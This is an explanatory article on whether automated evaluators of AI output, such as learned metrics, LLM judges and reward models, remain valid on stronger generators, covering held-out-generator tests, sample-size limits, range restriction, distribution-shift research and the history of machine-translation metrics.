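# Do automated evaluators stay valid as the AI systems they grade become stronger?

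## What are automated evaluators, and what is a held-out-generator test?

An automated evaluator is a program that scores or classifies the output of an AI system in place of a person. The system being graded is called the generator, and may be a translation program, a chatbot, an image model or an agent that writes code. Developers use evaluators to compare versions of a generator, fill leaderboards, label data and steer training. They usually build and check an evaluator on output from existing generators, then apply it to newer ones. To check whether it will work on new generators, researchers often use a held-out-generator test, in which they exclude one generator's output from the evaluator's training data and then test the evaluator on that output. A pass shows that the evaluator can handle a generator that was not in its training data. It does not establish that the evaluator can handle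 generators better than any used in training or testing, since better output may contain different mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to spot.

The main reason to have programs do the grading is cost. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, pointed out that a team developing a chatbot cannot pay people to rate every combination of settings it tries, and may not find enough raters who know a specialised topic. If the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, a short script that compares it with an answer key is enough. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) gives clinical reasoning in prose and multi-part mathematical proofs as cases where that is much harder. Language models can at least read such answers, and people adopted them as graders very quickly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) traces this enthusiasm to four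 assumptions (that models can stand in for human judgement, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap) and argues that people have adopted model graders faster than they have checked them.

### Five kinds of evaluator

A learned metric is a model trained on human ratings to score the quality of a text. Lowe and colleagues built an early example, ADEM, for dialogue. In one Twitter exchange, a person tells another to come and get a cookie. ADEM gave the reply "no way man" 3.4 out of 5, while the human rater gave it 5.

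A judge is a language model that grades one answer or picks the better of two. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) showed judges a user's request with two unnamed responses and asked them to choose A, B or a tie. They asked twice, swapping the order of the responses, and counted a win only if the judge picked the same system both times. A verifier is a judge that decides whether an answer is correct without seeing a reference answer. For example, it receives a proof and outputs "correct" or "incorrect".

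A reward model is an evaluator whose scores developers use to train the generator. In its usual form, described in *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), it produces a single number for an instruction and a response, and training pushes the generator towards responses with higher numbers. However, the term refers more to the evaluator's role in training than to a particular design. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the evaluator that guides training is a language model, either a fixed one or the generator itself, which changes as it trains.

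A detector identifies machine-made content. The detectors in *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) must distinguish real images from the output of eight image generators. A detector does not rate quality, but its developers, like those of evaluators, worry that it may fail on generators that were not used to develop it.

### What an evaluator has to get right

Validity is the degree to which an evaluator's scores support the conclusions people draw from them. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, where a test's validity depends on how people use its scores. For example, a mathematics exam may be a good basis for placing a pupil in a course but a poor one for assessing the teacher. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies this view to metrics for generated text and emphasizes the inferences people draw from a score.

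A judge can be consistent without being valid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to texts graded by seven judges. Some edits changed the property being graded and others did not. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when the property stayed the same, but only 0.319 for changing it when the property changed.

An evaluator can be used to judge whether one answer is correct, how often one system is correct, or which of several systems is best. It can do well at one of these and badly at another, as an example with ten invented verdicts shows. People and the evaluator both rate each answer from 1 to 5. The ground-truth label is the verdict the evaluator should reproduce, and it is "correct" when the human rating is 3 or more. The evaluator accepts an answer when it gives it a score of 3 or more.

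| Answer | Generator | Human rating | Ground-truth label | Evaluator's score | Evaluator's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | correct | 4 | accept |
| 2 | A | 4 | correct | 4 | accept |
| 3 | A | 4 | correct | 2 | reject |
| 4 | A | 2 | wrong | 1 | reject |
| 5 | A | 1 | wrong | 2 | reject |
| 6 | B | 5 | correct | 5 | accept |
| 7 | B | 4 | correct | 4 | accept |
| 8 | B | 2 | wrong | 4 | accept |
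| 9 | B | 2 | wrong | 3 | accept |
| 10 | B | 1 | wrong | 1 | reject |

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts, here four out of five. The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here three out of five. The Pearson correlation between the two columns of ratings (1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none) is 0.70, which most people in the field would be happy with. Yet the evaluator ranks B above A, accepting four of B's answers and two of A's, although A is right three times out of five and B only twice. All the wrong answers it accepts come from B.

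Average scores go wrong in a more regular way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work it out for a judge that marks answers correct or incorrect. If a share θ of a system's answers is truly correct, the share that the judge will accept, on average, is

true positive rate × θ + (1 − true negative rate) × (1 − θ).

With a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7, this comes to 0.3 + 0.6θ. A system that is right half the time scores 60%, one that is right 75% of the time scores 75%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. So the same judge overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones, and a real gain of ten points raises the score by only six. Anyone who knows the rates can correct the score by subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.6. But the rates have to be those for the generator being graded, and a developer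 who measured them on older generators is assuming they are the same for the new one.

If both rates are the same for every system, and add up to more than 1, the judge's errors don't change the ranking. They can change it when the rates differ between systems, as in the table. Gera and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy on single answers does not guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that rarely errs can still favour one system, and a mediocre judge can rank well if its errors are spread evenly across systems. They had 48 judges score 63 systems on 500 instructions each and compared the rankings with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous responses. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best judge reached 0.83, but judges that did better on single answers did not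 always rank the systems better.

Han and Kim found the same gap with five recent judges, on 4,000 Arena votes covering nine systems. Agreement with the individual votes was low throughout, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 but a tau of 0.89, so it reversed 2 of the 36 pairs of systems. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, reversed 15. Some of the disagreement on single votes surely comes from the voters, because only one user voted on each comparison.

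A high rank correlation can also be easy to get. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that a large pool of search systems that differ widely in quality inflates the correlation, even if the judge cannot tell the top few apart. Those few are usually the ones a developer cares about.

### Leaving one generator out

The held-out-generator test goes like this:

1. Collect output from several generators, preferably on the same questions.
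2. Obtain a ground-truth label for each output, from an answer key, an expert or human raters.
3. Set aside everything that one generator produced.
4. Train the evaluator on the labelled output of the others.
5. Run it on the output set aside and compare its verdicts with the labels.
6. Put that generator back, set aside the next one, and carry on until each has had its turn.

*When Are Predictions Enough?* uses eight image generators and runs eight rounds, each training on seven generators and holding out the eighth. Some of the data sets shared real images, so the protocol removes training rows that match the held-out test content. The paper also doesn't treat the eight results as independent, because any two rounds share six training generators and assuming independence can make the average look more certain than it is.

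The test can target any of the three kinds of conclusion. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) uses it for averages, predicting each left-out model's score or win rate without any human ratings of that model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports all three for a somewhat different program, which watches an AI agent work on a benchmark task and stops the run once it can predict success or failure. The paper leaves out each of 16 agents in turn on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The program's predictions were correct for 95% of the runs it stopped, the agents' estimated success rates were off by 1.1 percentage points on average, and the rank correlation with the full results was 0.991. The last two figures overstate the program's accuracy, because it stopped only about 35% of runs and the rest ran to the end and kept their true outcome.

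How new a left-out generator is to the evaluator depends on which other generators stay in the pool. All 16 agents used the same scaffold, the software that passes a model its tools and their results. On another benchmark, TerminalBench, Shi and colleagues also removed agents related to the left-out one from training. At the same confidence threshold, 82% of the program's predicted successes were real when they removed every agent with the same underlying model as the left-out agent, and 69% when they removed every agent with the same scaffold.

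Splitting the answers at random is a weaker test than holding out generators. The researcher shuffles all the answers together, trains the evaluator on most of them and tests it on the rest, so every generator in the test has also supplied training data. The evaluator can then do better by using patterns it learned from each generator's answers.

The held-out-generator test also has two stricter versions. In a later-generator test, every test generator came out after the researchers had collected the training data. In a strength-ordered test, researchers train the evaluator on weaker generators and test it on stronger ones. A test often meets both definitions, but it doesn't have to. A new generator may be a small model that is worse than last year's best, and researchers can order generators by strength even if all of them came out in the same month.

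The ordinary rotation guarantees neither. In a pool of eight generators, only one round tests the evaluator on the strongest generator after training it only on weaker ones. In each of the other seven, the evaluator could learn from at least one generator stronger than the one it is tested on. The average over all eight rounds is therefore weak evidence of how the evaluator does in the one round that most resembles a developer's situation when a better model arrives. Psychology's distinction between concurrent validity (agreement with a criterion measured at the same time) and predictive validity (agreement with one measured later) applies here. Test designers warn against using evidence of the first as a substitute for the second without a reason.

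### Two examples from 2017

The practice goes back at least to two 2017 papers on generated text. The systems in both are now obsolete, but the test design has hardly changed.

Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2017), in *Referenceless Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation*, built a learned metric for programs that turn structured data (a restaurant's name, area and price range, for instance) into a sentence. They had 2,460 outputs from three such programs, which crowd workers had rated from 1 to 6. In a five-way split of the whole data set, the basic version of their metric correlated with the ratings at 0.27. They then treated one program, LOLS, as unseen and trained the metric only on outputs from the other two. Its correlation with the ratings of LOLS outputs was 0.10, lower than the 0.14 of METEOR, a standard word-overlap score. With 100 rated LOLS outputs for training and 100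 more for validation, the correlation on the same test outputs was 0.34. A small sample from LOLS was therefore more useful than over a thousand rated outputs from the other programs. Adding artificial examples, made by inserting errors into sentences and lowering their ratings to match, narrowed the gap, with correlations of 0.25 without LOLS training data and 0.39 with it. Dušek and colleagues concluded that the metric generalises to unseen systems "to some extent", which seems fair, though they held out only one.

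Lowe and colleagues did rotate which source they held out. Their 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations came from four sources: two programs that select an existing reply (TF-IDF and the Dual Encoder), a neural network that writes its own (HRED), and people. When ADEM was trained on all four, its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.44 for single replies and at 0.954 for the sources' averages, though the second figure is based on only four points. When they left a source out of training and tested ADEM on that source's replies, the correlation was 0.20 for TF-IDF, 0.03 for the Dual Encoder, and 0.15 for both HRED and people, an average of 0.13. They read this as generalisation to every source but the Dual Encoder. They also reported a higher average of 0.37, but on the full test set, where three of the four sources had been in the training data.

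The fall from 0.44 to 0.13 probably exaggerates the effect of an unfamiliar source. Replies from a single source tend to vary less in quality than replies from four, which lowers any correlation, and the comparison doesn't include ADEM's correlation on a single source it had trained on. One of the four rounds is strength-ordered. Raters scored human replies highest, so the round that left them out trained ADEM on the three weaker sources and tested it on the best one. ADEM did about as poorly there as in the other rounds. On the full test set, removing human replies from training lowered the correlation the most, to 0.30, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 when any other source was removed.

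Two years later, *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested the metric on deliberately altered replies and found that just reversing the word order could distort its scores. None of the four sources produced reversed replies, so holding out each source in turn would not have exposed this fault.

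## What must be true for such a test to predict validity on stronger systems?

A pass on held-out generators supports a prediction about a future generator only with the help of some further premises. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The evaluator met a chosen standard (agreeing with 90% of the ground-truth labels, say) on each of several generators that supplied none of its training data.
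2. The labels were right, and no test output leaked into training.
3. Those generators are a random sample from some population of generators.
4. The future generator is another random draw from the same population.
5. The sample is large enough to rule out a high failure rate in that population.
6. So the evaluator will probably meet the standard on the future generator.

Researchers can check the labels, the leakage and the sample size, but not whether the future generator comes from the same population, because nobody has seen its output yet. The argument depends on that premise or some substitute for it. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) gives the usual formal setup, in which data come from "domains", such as hospitals, cameras or (here) generators. Each example comes from two random draws, first of a domain and then of an example from that domain. The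 paper argues that no method can generalise to every possible unknown domain, so "one must assume something about the test domains".

One could instead assume that differences between generators do not affect the evaluator's accuracy. This is reasonable for a script that compares a number with an answer key, since a correct "42" is the same string whichever model wrote it, but much less reasonable for a judge reading a proof.

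### Why a trend in capability breaks the argument

Text generators tend to improve over time, so a metric trained on human ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish the best systems of 2019. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020), which introduced a learned metric for generated text, called this problem quality drift.

Leading developers release flagship models largely because they beat the previous ones, so flagships are not random draws from a fixed population of generators. If they were, a new one would seldom be the best so far. With eight generators in the pool, the ninth would beat them all with probability 1/9, and the chance that the next three would each set a new record is 1/9 × 1/10 × 1/11, or about one in a thousand. Smaller, cheaper releases may still be like random draws, and if so, a test on today's pool is decent evidence about them.

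An evaluator can also pass every test while its accuracy steadily falls. Suppose it must reach 80% accuracy, and on eight held-out generators, from weakest to strongest, it scores 95, 94, 93, 91, 89, 87, 84 and 81. It passes all eight, with an average of 89%, but anyone who sees the scores in that order will expect it to fail on the ninth. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of data that change over the years, shows this pattern in real data. On its satellite images and on two prediction tasks with hospital records, models were more accurate on periods closer to their training data.

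Which generator a researcher leaves out therefore matters a good deal. Suppose the five generators in a pool solve 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of a set of maths problems. If the researcher leaves out the one at 50%, the evaluator only has to interpolate, because it still trains on mistakes made by both weaker and stronger generators, and the mistakes it is tested on probably resemble some of those. If the researcher leaves out the one at 70%, the evaluator has to extrapolate to a generator stronger than any it trained on.

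*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) formally distinguishes interpolation from extrapolation for new data that are a reweighting of the training groups. It proves that extrapolation is computationally much harder, although it doesn't need much more data. A stronger generator may pose a worse problem than the one studied there, because reweighting old generators can't produce a kind of mistake that none of them made.

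Adding more old generators to the pool may not help much either. *Evolving Domain Generalization* (2022) used series of data sets that change step by step. When the target was in the middle of the series, ordinary training improved with more data sets but levelled off at around seven. When the target is at the end, according to the paper, a longer series also puts it further from the centre of the training data. The paper's own method, which tries to learn the pattern of change, did improve with more data sets. So extrapolation may be possible, but it depends on the change being regular enough to learn.

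Training on the strongest available generators is also not always best. *LCEval* (Sharif, White and colleagues, 2020) trained a metric for image captions on machine-written captions from one program at a time. The metric's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.403 when the training captions came from the best of three programs and 0.421 when they came from the weakest. The gap is small, and the test captions came from people and two other programs, so the experiment did not test extrapolation to stronger programs. Sharif and colleagues still concluded that the training set would need new examples as captioning programs improved.

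### Eight generators are a sample of eight

A test with 10,000 labelled answers from each of eight generators has 80,000 answers but only eight observations of how well the evaluator handles an unfamiliar generator. Collecting more answers from those eight would measure the evaluator's accuracy on them more precisely, but would not help a developer estimate how much that accuracy varies from one generator to the next.

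The theory of learning across domains treats the number of domains separately from the number of data points. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) calls the number of domains needed the "domain sample complexity". *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) proves a guarantee for new domains that requires both enough training domains and enough examples within each. The guarantee holds for any distribution over domains, as long as the new domain comes from the same distribution as the training domains.

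At the usual 95% confidence level, passing on eight out of eight randomly chosen generators can't rule out that an evaluator would fail on up to 31% of the generators in the population. If it would fail on a share p of them, its chance of passing on all eight is (1 − p)⁸, which is about 5% when p is 31%. In general, after n passes out of n, the upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Held-out generators, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate for a new one |
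|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

With one failure in eight, the bound rises to 47%. All these figures hold only if the new generator comes from the same population, so they are best cases.

They also assume that the generators are independent. If the eight come from four companies, and each company's two models behave alike, the effective sample size is closer to four and the bound is closer to 53%. The evaluator that the developer finally uses is trained on all eight, so it has not been tested on a held-out generator.

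Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested how reliable confidence intervals are when they account for the choice of documents but not the choice of systems. They used three collections of machine-written summaries with human ratings, covering 58, 16 and 25 summarisation systems. They randomly split the systems and documents into two halves and used one half to compute a 95% confidence interval for the correlation between a metric's average score for each system and the average human rating. Then they checked whether the correlation in the other half fell inside the interval, which should happen about 95% of the time. When they resampled only the documents to build the intervals, it happened 58%, 70% and 68% of the time in the three collections. Resampling the systems as well raised these rates to 82%, 98%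 and 94%. Because the split was random, neither half contained systematically stronger systems.

### Why measured validity falls

An evaluator may do worse on a new, stronger generator because the generator's style is unfamiliar, its mistakes are harder to see, or its output varies less in quality than the old generator's. These causes call for different remedies, and only the second concerns the limits of what the evaluator can recognise.

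An unfamiliar style can make an evaluator less accurate whether or not the generator is strong. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two detectors on text from models absent from their training data. One mistook 23.25% of GPT-5.2's texts for human writing, but only 0.76% of DeepSeek V3.2's. The other missed about 3.5% of each model's texts. Since the second detector caught nearly all of GPT-5.2's texts, they can't have been inherently hard to detect. The first detector probably relied on cues that didn't fit GPT-5.2's style. The obvious remedy is labelled examples from the new generator, and in the test by Dušek and colleagues, about a hundred of these were more useful than a thousand from other programs.

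Such examples may not help with mistakes that the evaluator cannot recognise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a simple version of this problem, in which a judge's own answers to a set of questions serve as the answer key. A judge that is right on 80% of the questions will score a perfect model at 80%, because it marks the model wrong wherever the two differ. It will also accept a wrong answer when it made the same mistake. In the experiment, judges underrated models more accurate than themselves and tended to overrate less accurate ones, especially those from the same provider or family. The paper therefore recommends measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and model.

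The remaining cause, range restriction, can lower a correlation even when the evaluator works as well as before. The correlation depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences in quality rather than from the evaluator's errors. If every answer in the new pool is fairly good, quality varies less while the errors stay the same size, so the errors account for a larger share of the variation.

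To see by how much, suppose that an evaluator's score is a straight-line function of true quality plus a random error, and that in the old pool the scores have a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation with quality is r, then quality contributes a standard deviation of r and error contributes √(1 − r²). Let u be the spread of quality in the new pool divided by the spread in the old. Quality now contributes ru, error contributes the same as before, and the new correlation is

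r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.90 and u = 0.4, the correlation falls by 0.26 to 0.36 / 0.565, or 0.64, even though the evaluator's errors have not changed.

A developer can use the formula as a rough check. If the correlation on the new generators is near 0.64, the narrower range is enough to explain the fall, but if it is 0.40, something else has probably gone wrong too. The check is rough because it assumes that errors are the same size at every level of quality and that human ratings have no noise. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that even a metric that predicted the true average rating exactly would correlate imperfectly with noisy ratings.

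The effect is easy to find in practice. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) sorted audio clips into two or four bands by listeners' average ratings and found that the correlations of standard quality metrics within a band differed sharply from those over the whole range. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studied ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. Researchers had validated ROUGE on systems of very different quality, some about 5 points apart. But in the recent papers that Deutsch and colleagues surveyed, the average improvement over earlier systems was only 0.5 points, and ROUGE had almost no correlation with the human ranking for pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) therefore recommends continually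 collecting human ratings of state-of-the-art systems and testing metrics on those. Range restriction may also account for part of the fall in correlation among the top translation systems.

Range restriction still matters, because the evaluator is less useful for choosing between two good systems than you would expect from the old correlation. But training the evaluator on the new generator's output won't widen the range. Either the evaluator's errors must shrink, or the developer must average over more answers, which works only if the errors are random and don't consistently favour one system.

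Sellam and colleagues ran an experiment that partly separates the causes. They took translations from a 2017 competition for metrics, kept mostly low-rated ones for training and high-rated ones for testing, and varied the two selections independently. As the test translations got better, every metric agreed less with human ratings. Two of the metrics, sentence-level BLEU and BERTscore, were not trained on the ratings, so a lack of good translations in the training data can't explain their decline. Either closer ratings or subtler mistakes could explain it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

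Restricting the training data had a separate effect, and only on BLEURT. A version trained only on the ratings fell below BERTscore at a moderate restriction and below BLEU at a stronger one. A version first pre-trained on millions of artificially altered sentences stayed ahead until the most extreme setting, where it was trained on very bad translations and tested on excellent ones. Some of that drop may come from having less data, because that setting left only 11.9% of the training examples. Sellam and colleagues sorted individual translations rather than translation systems, so the test does not quite show what happens when the systems themselves become stronger.

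### The best case for the tests

Research on distribution shift, which studies how models perform on data unlike their training data, supports held-out tests more than the argument so far suggests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and measured each model's accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data, such as photographs from new camera locations or satellite images from later years. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models usually fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and tested on a re-collected version of it, and 98.4% for the satellite images. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same lines as modern neural networks.

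The lines are straight on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy to the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1). Miller and colleagues showed how a line can arise in a simple model, where two classes form round clouds of points and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. If the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, the line has a slope of about α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, models that are 80%, 90% and 99% accurate on familiar data score about 72%, 82% and 95% on shifted data, so their ranking stays the same.

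In a plot for evaluators, each point would show one evaluator's accuracy on old generators on one axis and on a new generator on the other. If the points fell on a rising line, the evaluator that did best on the old generators would also do best on the new one, which would help a developer choose among evaluators. But the developer still would not know whether the chosen evaluator would be accurate enough, because its accuracy depends on the slope and height of the line, which differ from one shift to another.

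*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) tested the pattern more widely, with over 31,000 image networks and 172 pairs of familiar and shifted data sets. Only some of the pairs showed a clear line. In others, networks with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data differed widely on shifted data, or every network did badly, or there was no pattern at all. But the best predictor of accuracy on one shifted data set was accuracy on other, held-out shifted data sets. This is the closest thing to direct support for held-out-generator tests, because success on some unfamiliar data predicted success on other unfamiliar data better than accuracy on familiar data did. The result is again about which network does better, though, and the data sets (such as sketches, clip art and photographs) do not form a series of increasing difficulty.

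The lines have clear exceptions. On a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied the same images and found cases where models that were more accurate on the familiar hospitals were less accurate on the new one. They found the same pattern to some extent on four of five other data sets. They argue that earlier researchers missed it by comparing too narrow a range of models. When Teney and colleagues kept only ordinary models trained for a fixed time, the inverse pattern disappeared from their own plots too.

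They explain this by a cue that helps on familiar data but misleads on shifted data, as when a classifier learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong labels make this worse. On digit images with a colour cue, accuracy on familiar and shifted data rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. Evaluators are vulnerable to both problems because human ratings are noisy and features such as length or fluency may correlate with quality in the output of weak generators but not strong ones.

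Two more recent papers question how much the straight lines show. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out when a shift will expose a model's reliance on a misleading cue, and found that most popular benchmarks contain no such shift. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the overall line hid subsets of the shifted data, sometimes more than half of it, where higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on the subset. For an evaluator, the worrying subset would be a strong generator's wrong answers, which may be so few that misjudging them barely affects the evaluator's overall accuracy.

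The way developers train generators is another reason to doubt that the lines carry over. In the simple model of Miller and colleagues, the direction of the shift has to be independent of the models being tested, and the line can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. Developers use evaluators to filter training data and reward better answers, which removes the mistakes those evaluators catch and leaves the ones they miss. This shifts the generator in a direction that depends on the evaluators.

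None of these distribution-shift studies plots evaluators of AI output. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measures the accuracy and calibration of reward models under shift, but it changes the language or artificially alters prompts and responses rather than using stronger generators. A developer with many evaluators could look for a line without paying for labels, by measuring how often pairs of evaluators agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree lie on a line with the same slope and intercept, and when accuracies don't, agreement rates don't either. The paper shows this for image classifiers. The method also needs output from the new generator, so it could warn a developer soon after a release but not before.

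## Did metrics for translation and other generated text stay valid as systems improved?

Machine translation has the longest record. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has tested metrics against human ratings of new systems every year since the late 2000s, while the systems went from hand-written rules to statistical models, neural networks and general-purpose language models. The metrics' agreement with human ratings has varied over that time, without a steady decline. Two metrics trained on ratings from 2019 and earlier still ranked language models well in 2024. In 2025, on harder texts and more languages, one of them did worse than plain word overlap.

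### How the metrics work, and how WMT tests them

BLEU, which dates from 2002, measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference, usually a professional's translation of the same text. For n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it is a penalty below 1.

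Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the plan on Monday". The translation "the committee approved the plan on Tuesday" matches 6 of 7 single words, 5 of 6 two-word sequences, 4 of 5 three-word sequences and 3 of 4 four-word sequences, so its BLEU score is 0.81 even though the day is wrong. "On Monday the panel backed the proposal" means the same as the reference but shares no three-word sequence with it, so its BLEU score is 0. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, which makes zeros rare, but translations still lose points for using synonyms of the reference's words.

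BLEURT is a learned metric built on BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. It reads the translation and the reference together, and a final layer turns the result into a predicted rating. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and human ratings. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes COMET as also using the source text, and as encoding source, translation and reference as separate lists of numbers before computing a score. A related metric, COMETKiwi, does not use the reference. Unlike BLEU, both BLEURT and COMET rely on training data that could go out of date.

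In each WMT competition, teams translate a new set of texts, people rate the translations, and the organisers compare every metric's scores with the ratings. At the system level, they check whether a metric ranks the translation systems as people do. At the segment level, they check whether it ranks different translations of the same passage as people do. Since learned metrics train on ratings from earlier years, most of these competitions are later-generator tests, or close to it.

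Metrics' scores from different years are hard to compare because both the human ratings and the statistics have changed, so it is safer to compare metrics with one another within a year than to compare one metric's scores across years. In 2019 raters scored each translation on a slider from 0 to 100. Freitag and colleagues instead had professional translators and trained raters mark every error, with 1 point for most minor errors, 5 for a major one and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. They made this change because crowd workers' ratings are not reliable enough for high-quality translations. The human ratings used to judge metrics can therefore also become unreliable as translation systems improve.

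BLEU's early history does not show a simple trend. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recounts that BLEU's formula hardly changed after 2002, but its correlation with human ratings for English and German changed every year from 2006 to 2016. The correlation was low for most of 2006 to 2012, possibly because strong rule-based systems tended to get low BLEU scores. By 2016 few such systems were left, and most metrics correlated well with ratings of the neural systems that came next. BLEU's validity apparently depended on which kinds of system were competing, and it improved when the rule-based systems dropped out.

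### The quality-drift experiment

Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT on mostly low-rated translations and tested it on mostly high-rated ones. They used the 2017 WMT ratings, which are unusually reliable because each translation has 15 human scores. They sorted the translations into ten equal groups from worst (1) to best (10). A translation in group B entered the training set with probability 1/B^α and the test set with probability 1/(11 − B)^α. The skew factor α controls how much the two sets differ in quality. When α is 0, they have the same mix of quality, and when it is 3.0, a translation from the best group has a one in a thousand chance of entering the training set.

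| Skew factor α | Training examples left, out of 5,344 | Expected share of them from the worst-rated tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50.7% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 30.3% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 20.4% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 11.9% | 84% |

The last column follows from the sampling formula.

One version of BLEURT learned only from these ratings. The other was first pre-trained on synthetic data, a step Sellam and colleagues designed to be general because they had no access to the future systems BLEURT would grade. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and produced about 6.5 million altered copies by using BERT to fill in blanked-out words, translating passages into another language and back, and deleting words. BLEURT then learned to predict several automatic measures of how each copy differed from its original, including BLEU and a classifier's estimate of whether the original implied the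 copy.

The version without pre-training fell below BERTscore at α = 1.0 and below BLEU from α = 1.5 on. BERTscore is an untrained metric that compares words by their meaning in context. The pre-trained version stayed ahead of both until α = 3.0. Every metric agreed less with the ratings as the test translations got better, which Sellam and colleagues say is usually explained by range restriction.

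Some of the harm probably came from the small size of the training set, about 640 examples at α = 3.0, rather than its low quality. In another experiment in the same paper, on sentences generated from structured data, a pre-trained BLEURT needed only 836 rated examples to be competitive, while the version without pre-training needed about a third of the 4,677 examples. The version without pre-training might therefore have struggled with 640 examples of any quality. A run on 640 randomly chosen translations would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

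The drift from one real year to the next was much gentler. Sellam and colleagues also trained BLEURT on earlier WMT competitions and tested it on the next, with these average agreements (Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100):

| Test year | Training examples | BLEU | BERTscore | BLEURT without pre-training | BLEURT with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,360 | 32.4 | 58.0 | 59.8 | 62.5 |
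| 2018 | 9,492 | 22.8 | 32.9 | 34.5 | 35.6 |
| 2019 | 147,691 | 22.7 | 32.0 | 33.2 | 33.8 |

Even without pre-training, BLEURT beat the untrained metrics each year. The drop after 2017 is weak evidence about the metrics because the later ratings are noisier. But BLEURT's lead over BERTscore shrank from 4.5 points to 1.8, even though BLEURT had far more training data by 2019. On the official 2019 measure, which ignores pairs of translations with similar ratings, the two tied at 33.6.

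### Do metrics fail on the best systems?

The organisers of the 2019 competition ranked the systems for each language pair by human rating, then recalculated each metric's correlation with the ratings as they dropped the weakest systems one at a time. Over all the systems, leading metrics often had correlations of 0.9. But in 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the pool shrank, and it was near zero or negative with only the best four systems left. A team could apparently learn very little from a metric about whether its new system beat the previous best.

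Mathur and colleagues replied that the test could not support this conclusion. If metrics fail on strong systems, the correlation should fall in all four language pairs where the best systems came close to human quality. It fell in German–English and English–German, but stayed level in English–Russian and rose in English–Chinese. It also fell in English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far worse than human translators.

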